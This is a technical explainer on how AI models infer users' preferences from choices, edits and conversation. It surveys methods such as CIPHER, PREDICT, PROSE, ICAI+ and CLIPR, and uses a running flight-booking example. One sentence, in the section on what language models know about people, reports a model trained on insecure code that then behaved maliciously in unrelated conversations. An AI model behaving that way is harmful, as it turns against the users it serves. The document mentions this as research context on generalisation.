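An assistant that reads instructions in context should still follow them in the situations they were written for. Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's proxy reward produces nearly the best behaviour in its original setting. Doubt arises only when hypotheses about the intended reward that agreed in that setting imply different behaviour in a new one. A user who says "nonstop only" while looking at a list of ordinary flights to Sydney should get a nonstop flight. If the only nonstop flight next month costs five times as much, the earlier instruction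 is no longer enough to determine which flight the user wants.

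## Proposing preferences that would explain a choice

The inferring model needs a record of something the user did, and it returns one or more sentences stating preferences that would explain it. The simplest record contains only what the user chose or made. In one version of Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' method, the model sees one example from the user, such as an email, and gets a single attempt at stating the preferences behind it. If the email is short and cheerful, the model can't tell whether the user likes such emails or just had little to say and good news to give.

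A fuller record includes what the user turned down. In a prompt from *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), the model is given a chosen and a rejected response and must propose principles that would favour the chosen one. Each principle must begin "Select the response that" and be at most 20 words long. If the choice were between flights, a similar principle might be "Select the flight that leaves after nine".

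When a user edits an assistant's draft, the draft can serve as the rejected option, and the model compares it with the edited version. Nobody has to compile a list of alternatives, because the user has seen the draft and decided to change it. An unedited draft is harder to interpret, since the user may have liked it or been in a hurry.

### Why one choice proves little

Even when both options are visible, many preferences could explain a choice. For example, Choice 1 from the table of flights fits "prefers nonstop flights", "avoids early departures" and "prefers the more expensive fare" equally well.

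The user's choice of flight leaves many possible preferences. Suppose the user can favour, oppose or ignore each of the three differences (no stop, a later departure and a higher fare), and that all their likes and dislikes are equally strong. There are then 27 possible profiles. Ten predict the flight the user took, ten predict the other flight, and seven predict a tie. The choice counts against ten profiles and leaves 17 possible. Real flights also differ in airline, airport and baggage allowance, and each further difference triples the number of profiles.

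Some of a user's actions don't reflect a preference. In a grid world that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built, a simulated user collects objects whose colours and shapes it likes, but also picks up neutral objects that lie on the shortest path. The written record doesn't show which objects were on that path, so the model can't distinguish the liked objects from the neutral ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat such cases as part of a wider "inversion problem", in which anyone inferring preferences has to separate them from the habits, impulses, biases and constraints that also affect behaviour.

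More choices help when we are unsure which feature mattered. Choice 2 counted against "prefers nonstop flights", and choice 3 against "prefers the more expensive fare". More choices help less when we are unsure how the user decides. A user who always books the second flight on the list would have made choices 1 and 2 whatever the flights were like. Choice 3 contradicts that rule, but another rule could always be found that fits all three choices.

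### Why simplicity does not separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that no amount of observed behaviour can settle how much of it reflects a person's goals and how much reflects the way they decide. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a decision rule p, which turns goals into behaviour. The rule contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, then a pair (p, R) fits the person when

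p(R) = π.

The argument makes the generous assumption that the assistant knows π completely. The assistant can therefore already predict everything the person will do and learns nothing from further observation.

Even then, every reward function R fits, because some decision rule ignores R and always produces π. Without an assumption about how people decide, the person's goals could therefore be anything. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this result with an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

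When several explanations fit the same choices, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair made up of a reward function, which represents the person's preferences, and a planner, which turns those preferences into behaviour. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. They then construct three pairs that fit any behaviour but that nobody would accept as an account of a person.

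| Decision rule | Reward function | The flight user it would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces π | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and books these flights anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for any other | Wants only to make exactly these bookings |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for any other | Dislikes every flight they book and always picks the worst |

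All three pairs in the table are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Given any fitting pair, one short instruction recovers π by applying the rule to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three takes only a few instructions to build from π, so none can be much more complex than the simplest fitting pair.

This step depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair takes one character to write and every other pair takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can perform operations such as applying a rule to a reward or reversing a sign. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but common programming languages can express these operations briefly.

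Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. For any rule p, define a reversed rule −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Reversing both the rule and the reward cancels out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A description of a user who wants uncomfortable flights and usually chooses badly is barely longer than a description of one who wants comfortable flights and usually chooses well, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

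The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the three in the table, because it would have to specify every bias and its strength. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Which pairs count as reasonable would also depend on who was judging, since Americans and Indians in another study explained the same behaviour in different ways.

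If this conjecture is right, Occam's razor favours the wrong answer. If instead the shortest description of someone's behaviour stated their real goals and biases and derived the behaviour from them, the correct pair would be as simple as any other, and Occam's razor would leave a tie. The reversed pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is right.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The exponential choice model makes one such assumption, that people are more likely to pick the better option. This rules out the reversed pair, but it leads the model to treat regular mistakes as preferences. A traveller who always overlooks the baggage fee would look like someone who doesn't mind paying it.

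### What a language model knows about people

A language model may be able to supply the missing assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what follows from behaviour alone, but a language model's training text also contains people's explanations of behaviour, such as the reasons for choices given in novels, reviews and advice columns. A model that draws on these will attribute choice 1 to a probable dislike of the stop or the early start, and is unlikely to attribute it to a love of high fares. The theorem still holds, because this inference relies on the added assumption that the explanations people usually give are usually right.

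A model uses its knowledge of people more reliably when it explains a choice in words than when researchers train its weights directly on examples. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code, which then behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to programming. A person shown the same examples would be unlikely to conclude that they should behave maliciously elsewhere.

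*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), a study of household robots, tested a language model on 96 scenarios in which it had to put objects where a particular user would want them. The model first saw four to ten placements, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. It then summarised them as a rule, in this case that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, and used only that rule to place new objects. The main experiments used a version of GPT-3.

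| What the model worked from | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| General knowledge only | 45.6% |
| The user's examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| The model's summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Without the examples, the model chose sensible places that were often not where the user kept things. It made the same kind of mistake when it had the examples but didn't summarise them. For instance, it put black socks in the drawer, where many people keep socks, although this user kept dark clothes in the closet. Writing the rule down first made the model less likely to overlook the user's own system. When a person wrote the summary, the model placed almost everything correctly, so nearly all the scenarios followed a rule that fits in a sentence or two, though real households may be less orderly.

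General knowledge helped more in the Preference-based Planning benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built for *Inferring the Unspoken*. Its 290 preferences, set in simulated homes, offices and shops, include 75 about details of an action, such as how full to fill a glass, 135 about how to handle or store things, and 80 about the order of tasks. In each test, a model receives three demonstrations and has to name the preference that matters for a new instruction.

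GPT-5.5 named the right preference for handling and storage 92.5% of the time with the demonstrations and 82.0% without them. For the order of tasks, it was right 78.0% of the time with them and only 18.7% without. A model can often guess a storage preference, since most people keep perishable food in the fridge, but it's much harder to guess whether someone wipes the surfaces before or after putting things away.

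A model's score on preferences it could guess is weak evidence that it has learned anything about the user. Xu and colleagues point out that common sense can't determine which of several reasonable options a person prefers, such as keeping eggs in the fridge or the pantry. An average score can also hide the fact that a model relying on what most people want will mostly fail users who want something else. For example, a traveller might prefer a more expensive flight because the higher fare earns more loyalty points, and a model that never proposes this explanation would keep misinterpreting their bookings. The cultural differences that Armstrong and Mindermann describe raise the same concern, because a model may have learned one group's explanations better than another's.

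Proposals can also be too vague to be useful. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that earlier methods, which inferred preferences in a single step, tended to produce generic preferences. "Prefers convenient flights" would fit choice 1, but it is little help in choosing between a short flight at dawn and a longer one at noon.

Some methods have the opposite fault and propose preferences that are too specific. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that, in test runs, principles drawn from single comparisons were often heavily tailored to those comparisons. In TidyBot, older versions of GPT-3 were more likely to list individual objects from the examples than to state a rule. One placed 84.1% of the objects from the examples correctly but 75.7% of new ones, while the newer version did about equally well on both.

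### Inferring preferences from edits

When a user edits a draft written by an assistant, the assistant can compare the original with the edited version. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a method that uses these comparisons. CIPHER stores a short description of the user's preferences for each document it has worked on. When a new document arrives, it finds the most similar earlier ones, has a language model condense their descriptions into one, and writes a draft that follows it. If the user changes very little, CIPHER stores the description it just used. If the user changes more, it shows the model both versions and asks what preference would explain the edits.

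Without the threshold for small edits, a model prompted to explain why the user left a draft alone would tend to infer that the user has no preference, when in fact the draft had already satisfied the user's preference.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on writing summaries and emails, with 200 documents for each task. GPT-4 played the user, whose preferences depended on the document's source. For example, the user preferred encyclopedia pages summarized in bullet points and news articles retold as a story for young children. The assistant was never told the source. The researchers counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that the user had to insert, delete or replace.

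| Method | Summaries: total edits | Emails: total edits |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated each time | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut the edits to summaries by almost a third and the edits to emails by 73%. On summaries, assuming a single preference for every document was worse than learning nothing, probably because the model then used a style that was wrong for most of them. An assistant should therefore store the circumstances along with the preference, since someone who avoids early departures on holiday may be happy to take them for work.

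The remaining gap is large, especially for summaries. Gao and colleagues found that most of the failures there arose in the inference step, where the model often captured only some of what the user wanted. For Reddit posts, the user wanted a brief second-person narrative that showed emotion and invited reflection. One of the model's early descriptions was "Concise and coherent storytelling". A later one included the second person, but the model often missed this detail. Condensing several descriptions made this worse, because the model tended to keep a general word such as "narrative" and drop the more specific "second-person narrative".

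The prompt's wording may have contributed. It asked for the user's "generic preference" and told the model to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used". These instructions should discourage explanations that fit only one document, but they also discourage the model from proposing the unusual preferences that a personal assistant needs to learn.

The edit counts are a noisy measure of how accurately CIPHER inferred the user's preferences. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found a correlation below 0.5 between that accuracy and the amount of editing in this test, partly because two drafts that follow the same preferences can differ greatly in wording. Human judgements support the main result, though the sample was small. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and by majority vote they preferred CIPHER's summary to the best competing method's in 73.3% of the pairs. CIPHER's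 summaries lost most of their comparisons with summaries written from the true preferences.

### Collecting several explanations before choosing one

If a model gives only one explanation for a choice and later evidence rules it out, no alternative is left. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) address this by extending *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which summarises a set of pairwise choices as a short list of written principles. They argue that a single explanation per choice misses much of what goes into a complex decision. Their method has a model debate each comparison as several personas, then derives principles from all the competing reasons. A language model or a decision tree uses these principles to predict choices.

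For flight choice 1, a persona with a meeting might cite the risk of a missed connection, while a parent persona might cite how hard it is to reach an airport before six. Both explanations would then be available for choice 2.

In tests on two sets of creative-writing preferences, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, the debate improved average prediction over methods that derive principles without it and over prompts that ask the model to deliberate. Language-model judges also preferred the resulting lists of principles. The gain in prediction is the stronger evidence, since a model may well prefer a list because it resembles what a model would write. The personas make it more likely that the right explanation is among the candidates, but they add no new facts about the user, so the user's other choices are still needed to identify it.

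Wojtowicz and colleagues collect reasons across a whole domain before they consider any particular user. Their "weights to words" pipeline has five stages:

1. It draws pairs of options from a collection, such as a list of films, and makes sure that some pairs are similar and others very different.
2. A language model writes the same number of reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. The model groups these reasons into themes and turns the most important ones into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
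4. For each dimension, the model judges which of two options ranks higher, or that the difference is negligible. A Bradley–Terry model converts these judgements into a score for every option.
5. A regression finds the direction in the options' 4,096-number descriptions that best reproduces the scores.

One film dimension is emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* as the low example and *The Color Purple* as the high one. Even before the user makes any choices, restricting their weights to such dimensions uses the language model's knowledge of people. For example, alphabetical order never becomes a dimension because nobody gives it as a reason for watching a film.

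Such a list could leave out things that matter. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much of the variation between randomly drawn options the dimensions capture. They call this share coverage, which is different from the share of choices to which a preference statement applies. They compared it with the share captured by principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions of greatest variation, whether or not those directions mean anything to a person. They also measured how independent each dimension is of the others, on a scale from 0 (redundant) to 1 (uncorrelated).

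| Domain | Dimensions | Variation captured | Share of the maximum possible | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% | 0.88 |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% | 0.54 |

Much of the variation between options is irrelevant to anyone's choice, so capturing 15% of it isn't necessarily a poor result. In the experiments with people, the named dimensions predicted choices between films and between responses to moral dilemmas about as well as the same number of principal components, or better. The result for language-model responses is more worrying, because the named dimensions captured 6% of the variation, while the best 15 directions would have captured about 43%. Qualities such as clarity, structure and conciseness probably overlap, which would explain the low independence.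 Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test this domain with people, so it's unclear whether the missing variation affects people's choices.

The pipeline also needs a known domain and a collection of options. A flight assistant could meet these conditions, but a general assistant that books flights and edits eulogies would need a separate list of dimensions for each task. Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that the dimensions may inherit biases from the model that generates them, and they didn't check their lists against an independent one. If the model leaves out a reason, the pipeline can't learn that reason's weight from any user's choices.

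### Whether errors come from inferring or from planning

When an assistant does the wrong thing, it may have misunderstood the user, or understood and acted badly. The Preference-based Planning benchmark separates these cases by also giving models the true preference, which removed almost all of GPT-5.5's errors on handling and storage. Averaged across these tasks and those about order, its plans needed 14.00 edits when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 7.45 when it first wrote down an inferred preference, and 4.96 when it received the true one. Xu and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly at acquiring preferences. They also found that every language model they tested carried out the literal instruction more than 95% of the time, so the errors didn't come from misunderstanding the request.

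The conclusion needs a qualification for preferences about the order of tasks, such as wanting a hotel booked only after the flight is confirmed. The correct plans for these preferences averaged about 36 steps. GPT-5.5's plans needed 21.92 edits when it planned directly, 12.48 when it first wrote down the preference it inferred, and 9.77 when it was given the true preference. Failing to infer the preference therefore accounted for more than half of the error in direct planning. But once the model had written down a preference, more than three quarters of the remaining error would have occurred even if that preference had been correct, and better proposals would do little to reduce that part.

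The kind of record greatly affected inference. GPT-5.5 read exact logs of each action and named 85.3% of the preferences correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from video and named 57.7%. Models that worked from video also had more trouble when the new task was in a different room. For preferences about task order, Gemini's accuracy fell from 68.2% in the same room to 52.1% in a new one, while GPT-5.5's fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the video models had partly associated the preference with how the room looked. A booking assistant has an easier job here because its records already list fares and times as text.

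In other respects, the benchmark is easier than real use. Its preferences come from a fixed list that people wrote, and each test supplies the relevant demonstrations, whereas a real assistant would have to find them in months of mostly unrelated history. The benchmark is still realistic in one way, because each demonstration can show several habits at once and the assistant can tell which ones matter only from the new instruction. For example, someone who washes an apple, cuts it and leaves it by the door has shown three possible preferences, but only the last is relevant to a request to put the shopping away.

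## Revising the set when prediction and choice differ

Each new choice tests the preference statements that the model has proposed. PREDICT, a method from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, revises these statements by comparing the assistant's prediction with what the user did. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) develops PREDICT into a method called PROSE.

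### The refinement loop

Both methods run nearly the same loop whenever the user provides a new example, such as an email they wrote:

1. The executor does the same task with the current preference set, which is empty at the start. The result is the candidate behaviour.
2. If the candidate behaviour matches what the user did, the loop stops.
3. If it differs, the inferring model receives both versions and rewrites the preference set to explain the difference.
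4. In PROSE, the loop also stops if the rewrite leaves the set unchanged.
5. The executor does the task again with the new set, and the loop returns to step 2. It ends after at most three rewrites in PREDICT and five in PROSE.

An exact match between prediction and choice is a realistic goal when the task is to collect objects in a grid. Two emails written separately from the same notes will almost never match word for word, so a writing assistant needs another criterion for when to stop revising the set.

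The new attempt in step 5 shows the effect of the rewritten statement. Suppose the user writes short, friendly emails and the assistant's first attempt is long and formal. The model adds "be brief", and the next attempt is a single cold sentence. Comparing it with the user's email shows that the tone is still wrong and the email is now too short. A model that saw only the first attempt would have had no evidence that the assistant would overdo the brevity.

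PROSE also keeps the descriptions from every pass through the loop. It splits them into components, pools the components, and then tests them on other examples, so the result depends less on the last description.

### What each part of the loop adds

The first of PREDICT's two test tasks uses the grid world described earlier, with seven coloured shapes on a five-by-five grid. Each simulated user likes one colour and one shape and dislikes another colour and another shape. The assistant sees five examples from each of ten users. Its executor is a route planner that collects every object favoured under the preference set and avoids those disfavoured under it. Each liked colour or shape among the collected objects adds a point, and each disliked one subtracts a point.

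The other task is to write summaries and emails. GPT-4o plays the users, who each have four unusual preferences. One user wants sharply critical emails with short, punchy sentences, parenthetical asides and assertive expressions. The user and the assistant write separately from the same material, and a language model rates how clearly the assistant's text shows each of the user's true preferences, from −2 to +2. PROSE used only the writing task.

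To compare results across tasks, the researchers set the score of an executor with no preferences to 0 and the score of one with the true preferences to 100. They then added the parts of the loop one at a time.

| Added to the user's example | Reported gain, PREDICT | Reported gain, PROSE |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's first attempt, for comparison | 2.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Further rewrites, still using the first attempt | 4.3 points | 7.8 points |
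| A fresh attempt after each rewrite | 3.9 points | 3.2 points |

PREDICT's figure of 2.3 points doesn't fit the paper's other results. Its scores for each task imply an average gain of about 0.8 points, with a gain of nearly 8 on summaries and losses of 2 to 3 on emails and in the grid. The paper's total of 9.0 points for the whole loop is also consistent with 0.8 and not with 2.3. In PREDICT, then, a single comparison helped little on average, and most of the benefit came from repeating it. PROSE's results also suggest that repetition matters more, since, judging by its standard errors, only the gain from further rewrites is clearly distinguishable from random variation.

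Better prompts contributed more to PROSE's gains than its loop did. PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER, the earlier method that learns from edits. A stripped-down PROSE that made one inference and ran no checks, much as CIPHER does, still scored 21 points higher than CIPHER because of its better prompts. The loop and the checks that follow it added the other 12 points.

The user's own texts were also a strong alternative to refined sentences. Averaged over four models, an executor that saw the user's earlier writing scored 1.37 on a scale from −2 to +2, while one that saw PROSE's description scored 1.07. With GPT-4o alone, the two were about level. Giving the executor both worked best, at 1.49 on average. The descriptions conveyed tone better than the examples did, but conveyed form less well. When a user wanted summaries in the style of a tweet, the model often wrote several statements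 about hashtags and emojis without naming the style that explained them. A loop that lists differences can easily produce this result, since each difference seems to need its own statement.

The full version of PREDICT used about six times as many tokens as its single-step version, and PROSE reports the same ratio. The later checks use some of these tokens. Once finished, the description takes up about a tenth of the prompt space that the examples would.

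These experiments used GPT-4o and models of its generation, which are now far behind the best. A current model might need fewer rewrites to reach the same description. Each rewrite might also improve the description more, since PREDICT's results improved faster than other methods' results as the underlying model got better.

### Rewriting a statement with its failures and successes

PREDICT revises the whole set after one example, whereas ICAI+, the method in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, revises a single statement based on many choices. It tests each proposed statement on up to 100 comparisons where the preferred option is known. In most of the experiments, it dropped statements that were right less than 55% of the time, kept those that were right at least 65% of the time, and rewrote those in between.

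To rewrite a statement, the inferring model receives comparisons that the statement gets wrong and comparisons that it gets right. The new version should correct the errors and must keep the correct predictions. The model must work out when the statement fails, then add a condition, an exception or more precise wording. The new version goes through the same tests as any other candidate, so it can still fail if it introduces more errors than it corrects.

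Many of the resulting statements contain an exception. One is a preference for concrete details about features, except when the prompt asks for brevity or a simplified format. The original method, which doesn't rewrite, produced simpler statements, such as a preference for bullet points.

The researchers tested whether rewriting helped by comparing statements rewritten at least once with statements that had passed the same filters without being rewritten. Majority votes among ten rewritten statements predicted choices significantly better. With filtering and rewriting together, a majority vote predicted 64.6% of held-out choices, up from 60.7% for the original method. When a language model decided from the full list, accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

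The comparisons came from many people judging AI responses, so the exceptions describe what people tend to want. One person's bookings would rarely provide 100 comparisons, and with only a handful, the model could write an exception for each failure and learn nothing general.

### Revising only after an unusual drop in accuracy

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, take a more cautious approach. They argue that a method that rewrites its preferences after every correction is fragile, because one ambiguous answer can spoil a set that was working well. Their method, CLIPR, learns from conversation as well as from choices:

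1. The model looks through some typical requests and the possible responses to each, without knowing which ones the user prefers. It looks for differences that the conversation hasn't yet covered, such as whether a drink is hot or cold.
2. It asks the user about these differences, with a limit of ten questions in the main experiments, and turns the answers into a list of preference statements.
3. The executor uses the list to make decisions in batches. The user accepts each decision or names the option they wanted.
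4. After every 10 or 25 decisions, depending on the task, CLIPR checks whether the latest batch was unusually bad.
5. If it was, the model decides whether the errors deserve a closer look. If so, it asks the user a question and then judges whether the answer calls for a change.
6. A revised list replaces the old one only if it is at least as accurate on the decisions made under the old one.

The test in step 4 is

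μ − a > ασ,

where a is the accuracy of the latest batch, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all batches so far, and α is 1.5. Suppose the executor gets 9, 8, 9, 8 and then 5 decisions right in batches of ten. The mean is 7.8 and the standard deviation is about 1.5, so CLIPR steps in when a batch falls below about 5.6, and the last batch does. A batch with 8 right would have changed nothing.

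This test can miss poor performance in two ways. First, the history includes the latest batch, so a bad batch lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation against which it is judged. With α at 1.5, no drop in the second or third batch can be large enough to trigger a question. Second, the test compares the assistant only with its own record, so it won't flag an assistant that is consistently wrong half the time. CLIPR always intervenes after the first batch, which partly makes up for this.

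Hyk and Saisubramanian tested the method on requests to a kitchen robot, tidying a house and fetching objects. In the fetching task, the user had a strict ranking in each of ten categories, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, following a fixed profile. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the profile, averaged across four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

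| Method | Kitchen | Tidying | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| TidyBot, which summarises solved examples | 75.3 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
| CIPHER, better version | 72.8 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| GATE, which asks questions and keeps the transcript | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| CLIPR | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |

CLIPR's lead is negligible in the kitchen and small for tidying, where its accuracy varied widely from model to model. On the fetching task, the two methods that relied on solved examples did no better than having no information. Eleven examples are probably too few to reveal ten rankings, which a user can simply state. Much of CLIPR's advantage may therefore come from asking the user, and these figures don't separate that from the effect of its revisions. CLIPR also made up to 96% fewer model calls than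 CIPHER.

A separate experiment tested the check in step 6. The simulated user gave misleading answers to CLIPR's follow-up questions, contradicting both its real preferences and its own earlier answers. The check rejected 25 of the 33 revisions the model proposed across the three tasks. Compared with accepting every proposal, using the check raised accuracy by 6.0 percentage points in the kitchen task, 1.8 in tidying and 11.1 in fetching.

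The rule still accepted eight revisions based on misleading answers. It accepts ties, so a bad statement can pass if it doesn't affect any decision in the sample. The sample also covers only the decisions made since the list last changed, so a revision could undo something the assistant learned before then.

The feedback loop also helped CLIPR recover from a bad start. When the researchers started it with no statements, or with the opposite of the right ones, it did significantly better with the loop than without it.

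### What to change after flight choice 4

After the first three bookings in the flight example, the assistant's set might contain "avoids early departures" and "otherwise prefers the cheaper flight". For choice 4, the assistant would predict the $420 flight at 10:00, but the user took the $170 flight at 06:30.

One explanation is that the user will pay $60 to avoid an early start, as in choices 1 and 2, but not $250. A numerical reward function could have captured this from the beginning. If it subtracted one point per dollar and 100 points for leaving before seven, it would predict all four choices correctly.

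Another explanation is that 06:30 doesn't count as early for this user. They may live near the airport, or the first train may arrive just too late for a 06:00 flight. "Avoids departures before 06:30, otherwise prefers the cheaper flight" also fits all four choices.

The choice may also have been a mistake. The user might have sorted the list by price and booked the first flight without looking at the time. In that case, the set was right and should stay the same.

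With the earlier likelihoods of 0.9 for a fit and 0.1 for a misfit, choice 4 favours either revised explanation over a slip by nine to one. A revision is more probable than a slip unless, before the choice, it was less than one-ninth as likely as the original statement. A price limit easily meets this condition because nearly everyone has one. A cut-off between 06:00 and 06:30 is a more specific guess, so it deserves a lower prior.

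Later bookings could separate the three explanations. In this table, both flights are nonstop and the entries show which one the user should take.

| Next choice | Price limit | 06:30 isn't early | Choice 4 was a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $170 at 06:30 or $200 at 10:00 | 10:00 | 06:30 | 10:00 |
| $170 at 06:00 or $420 at 10:00 | 06:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |

The three methods would probably treat choice 4 differently. PREDICT would start rewriting at once. Its prompt for writing tasks instructs the model to make the fewest possible changes and not to "qualify, dilute, or soften existing preferences." This helps keep descriptions of a writing style from becoming vague, but it would steer the model away from the most plausible repair, which is to qualify the statement with a price. The ICAI+ prompt calls for that kind of exception, but ICAI+ would leave "avoids early departures" unchanged because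 the statement applies to three of the four choices and is right about two, and 67% is just accurate enough.

CLIPR would most likely do nothing, since one error in a batch of ten is ordinary. If it did act, the user could settle the question by replying "not for $250". CLIPR's check on revisions could not distinguish between a price limit and a later cut-off, because both get all four choices right.

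### Slips, circumstances and changes of mind

Once an assistant has a longer record of the user's choices, it can consider two more explanations for a choice it didn't predict. The user's circumstances may have been different, perhaps because they were paying for a holiday when an employer had paid for the earlier trips. Or the user may have changed their mind about early flights. Each explanation would lead to a different pattern of unexpected choices, and the assistant should respond differently to each.

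| Explanation | When similar surprises should appear | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing preference | Whenever the price gap is large, including in old bookings | Add the price limit |
| Slip | At no particular time | Leave the set unchanged |
| Different circumstances | Only on trips of the same kind | Attach the circumstances to the statement |
| Change of mind | In most bookings after a certain date | Replace the statement and rely less on old bookings |

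None of these patterns is visible after a single surprise. And as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, even a complete record of choices isn't enough to distinguish goals from mistakes without some assumption about how people decide.

One way forward is to state the assumption openly and estimate both parts together. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, built a model with one group of parameters for what an agent values and another for how it turns those values into actions. For a single decision among n options, the probability of choosing a is

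P(a) = (1 − ε) × exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′)) + ε / n.

U(a) is the value of option a to the agent, and the sum covers all options a′. The fraction is the exponential choice model from earlier. The new parameter ε is the lapse rate, the probability that the agent picks at random. For decisions over several rounds, the full model also allows the agent to look only one step ahead, to give distant consequences less weight, and to repeat its last action out of habit.

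The lapse rate limits how much evidence one odd choice can provide. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, one of two flights scores ten points higher than the other after multiplying by β. Under the exponential model alone, the user would take the lower-scoring flight about once in 22,000 bookings, so a single slip would all but rule out the hypothesis. With a lapse rate of 5%, the user would take it about once in 40, and a well-supported hypothesis could remain in the set.

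Abels and colleagues fitted the joint model to the choices of language-model agents, not people. Three language models played three games in which their own earnings could conflict with a partner's, with equality or with the environment. The researchers gave the agents 24 profiles of priorities to follow. The joint model predicted held-out choices better than a model that assumed the agents followed their instructions perfectly. On most measures, it also did better than a model that estimated the agents' preferences but assumed they planned with almost no errors.

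The results also show how much the setting can affect an inferred preference. Agents given identical instructions in three games to care only about the environment had average estimated environmental weights of 0.99, 0.88 and 0.42. An assistant that saw a similar shift between a user's work trips and holidays shouldn't assume that the user's values had changed. The user might be applying the same values differently, or the choice model might suit one setting better than the other.

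Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the two parts together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them. For example, an agent that contributes little to a shared fund may not care about its partner, or may not be thinking ahead. They also ran 100 of their 500 scenarios in each game ten times per agent, which showed directly how much each agent's choices varied. A personal assistant lacks this evidence because users don't make the same choice repeatedly from a fresh start.

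*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the circumstances in which users choose. It turns each of a user's past comparisons into a list of numbers, then replaces that list with the nearest entry in a codebook that all users share. The entry is meant to capture a lasting trait and leave out the details of the occasion. For example, one person who wants direct answers at work and another who wants them while shopping might share an entry for valuing efficiency. A second step combines the user's entries with the current situation to predict what they will prefer.

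The method held up well when the current conversation had little in common with the user's earlier ones. Its performance fell by 0.043, while that of two methods that describe users in words fell by 0.178 and 0.144. Its overall advantage was small. On one set of conversations, it predicted 59.4% of choices, compared with 57.5% for the best alternative and 56.3% for a model given no information about the user. One version of EpiPersona writes out the preference it predicts for the current situation but still represents the user's lasting traits as numbers. Preference statements that include the circumstances in which they apply could similarly separate lasting traits from situational preferences, but in words.

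Changes of mind have received less attention in this work. PREDICT's checks assume that a preference will be visible across examples from similar contexts and a reasonable span of time. CLIPR explicitly assumes that preferences are stable, and its safeguard against bad revisions would block good ones if preferences changed. Suppose a user avoids early flights in twelve bookings, then becomes an early riser and chooses them in the next three. The old statement correctly predicts 12 of the 15 bookings and its opposite only 3, so the check would reject the correct revision. Testing revisions on recent bookings alone would let the assistant adapt sooner, but a couple of uncharacteristic bookings could then overturn a correct statement.

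### When the model expects people to be rational

*Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for AI systems, cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues as evidence that language models tend to assume people are more rational than people really are. A model with this tendency will tend to infer a good reason for every choice, even those that had none. If the user booked the 06:30 flight by mistake, the model may infer that they have started to enjoy early mornings.

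Later results are broadly consistent with this, though less direct. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of human participants in experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. On average, the models' decisions were closer to the optimum than those of the human participants, but the models reproduced some human biases. When forecasting in stable conditions, they overreacted to random changes, though less than people do. In unstable conditions, people react slightly too little and the models reacted even less, so they weren't more rational in every respect.

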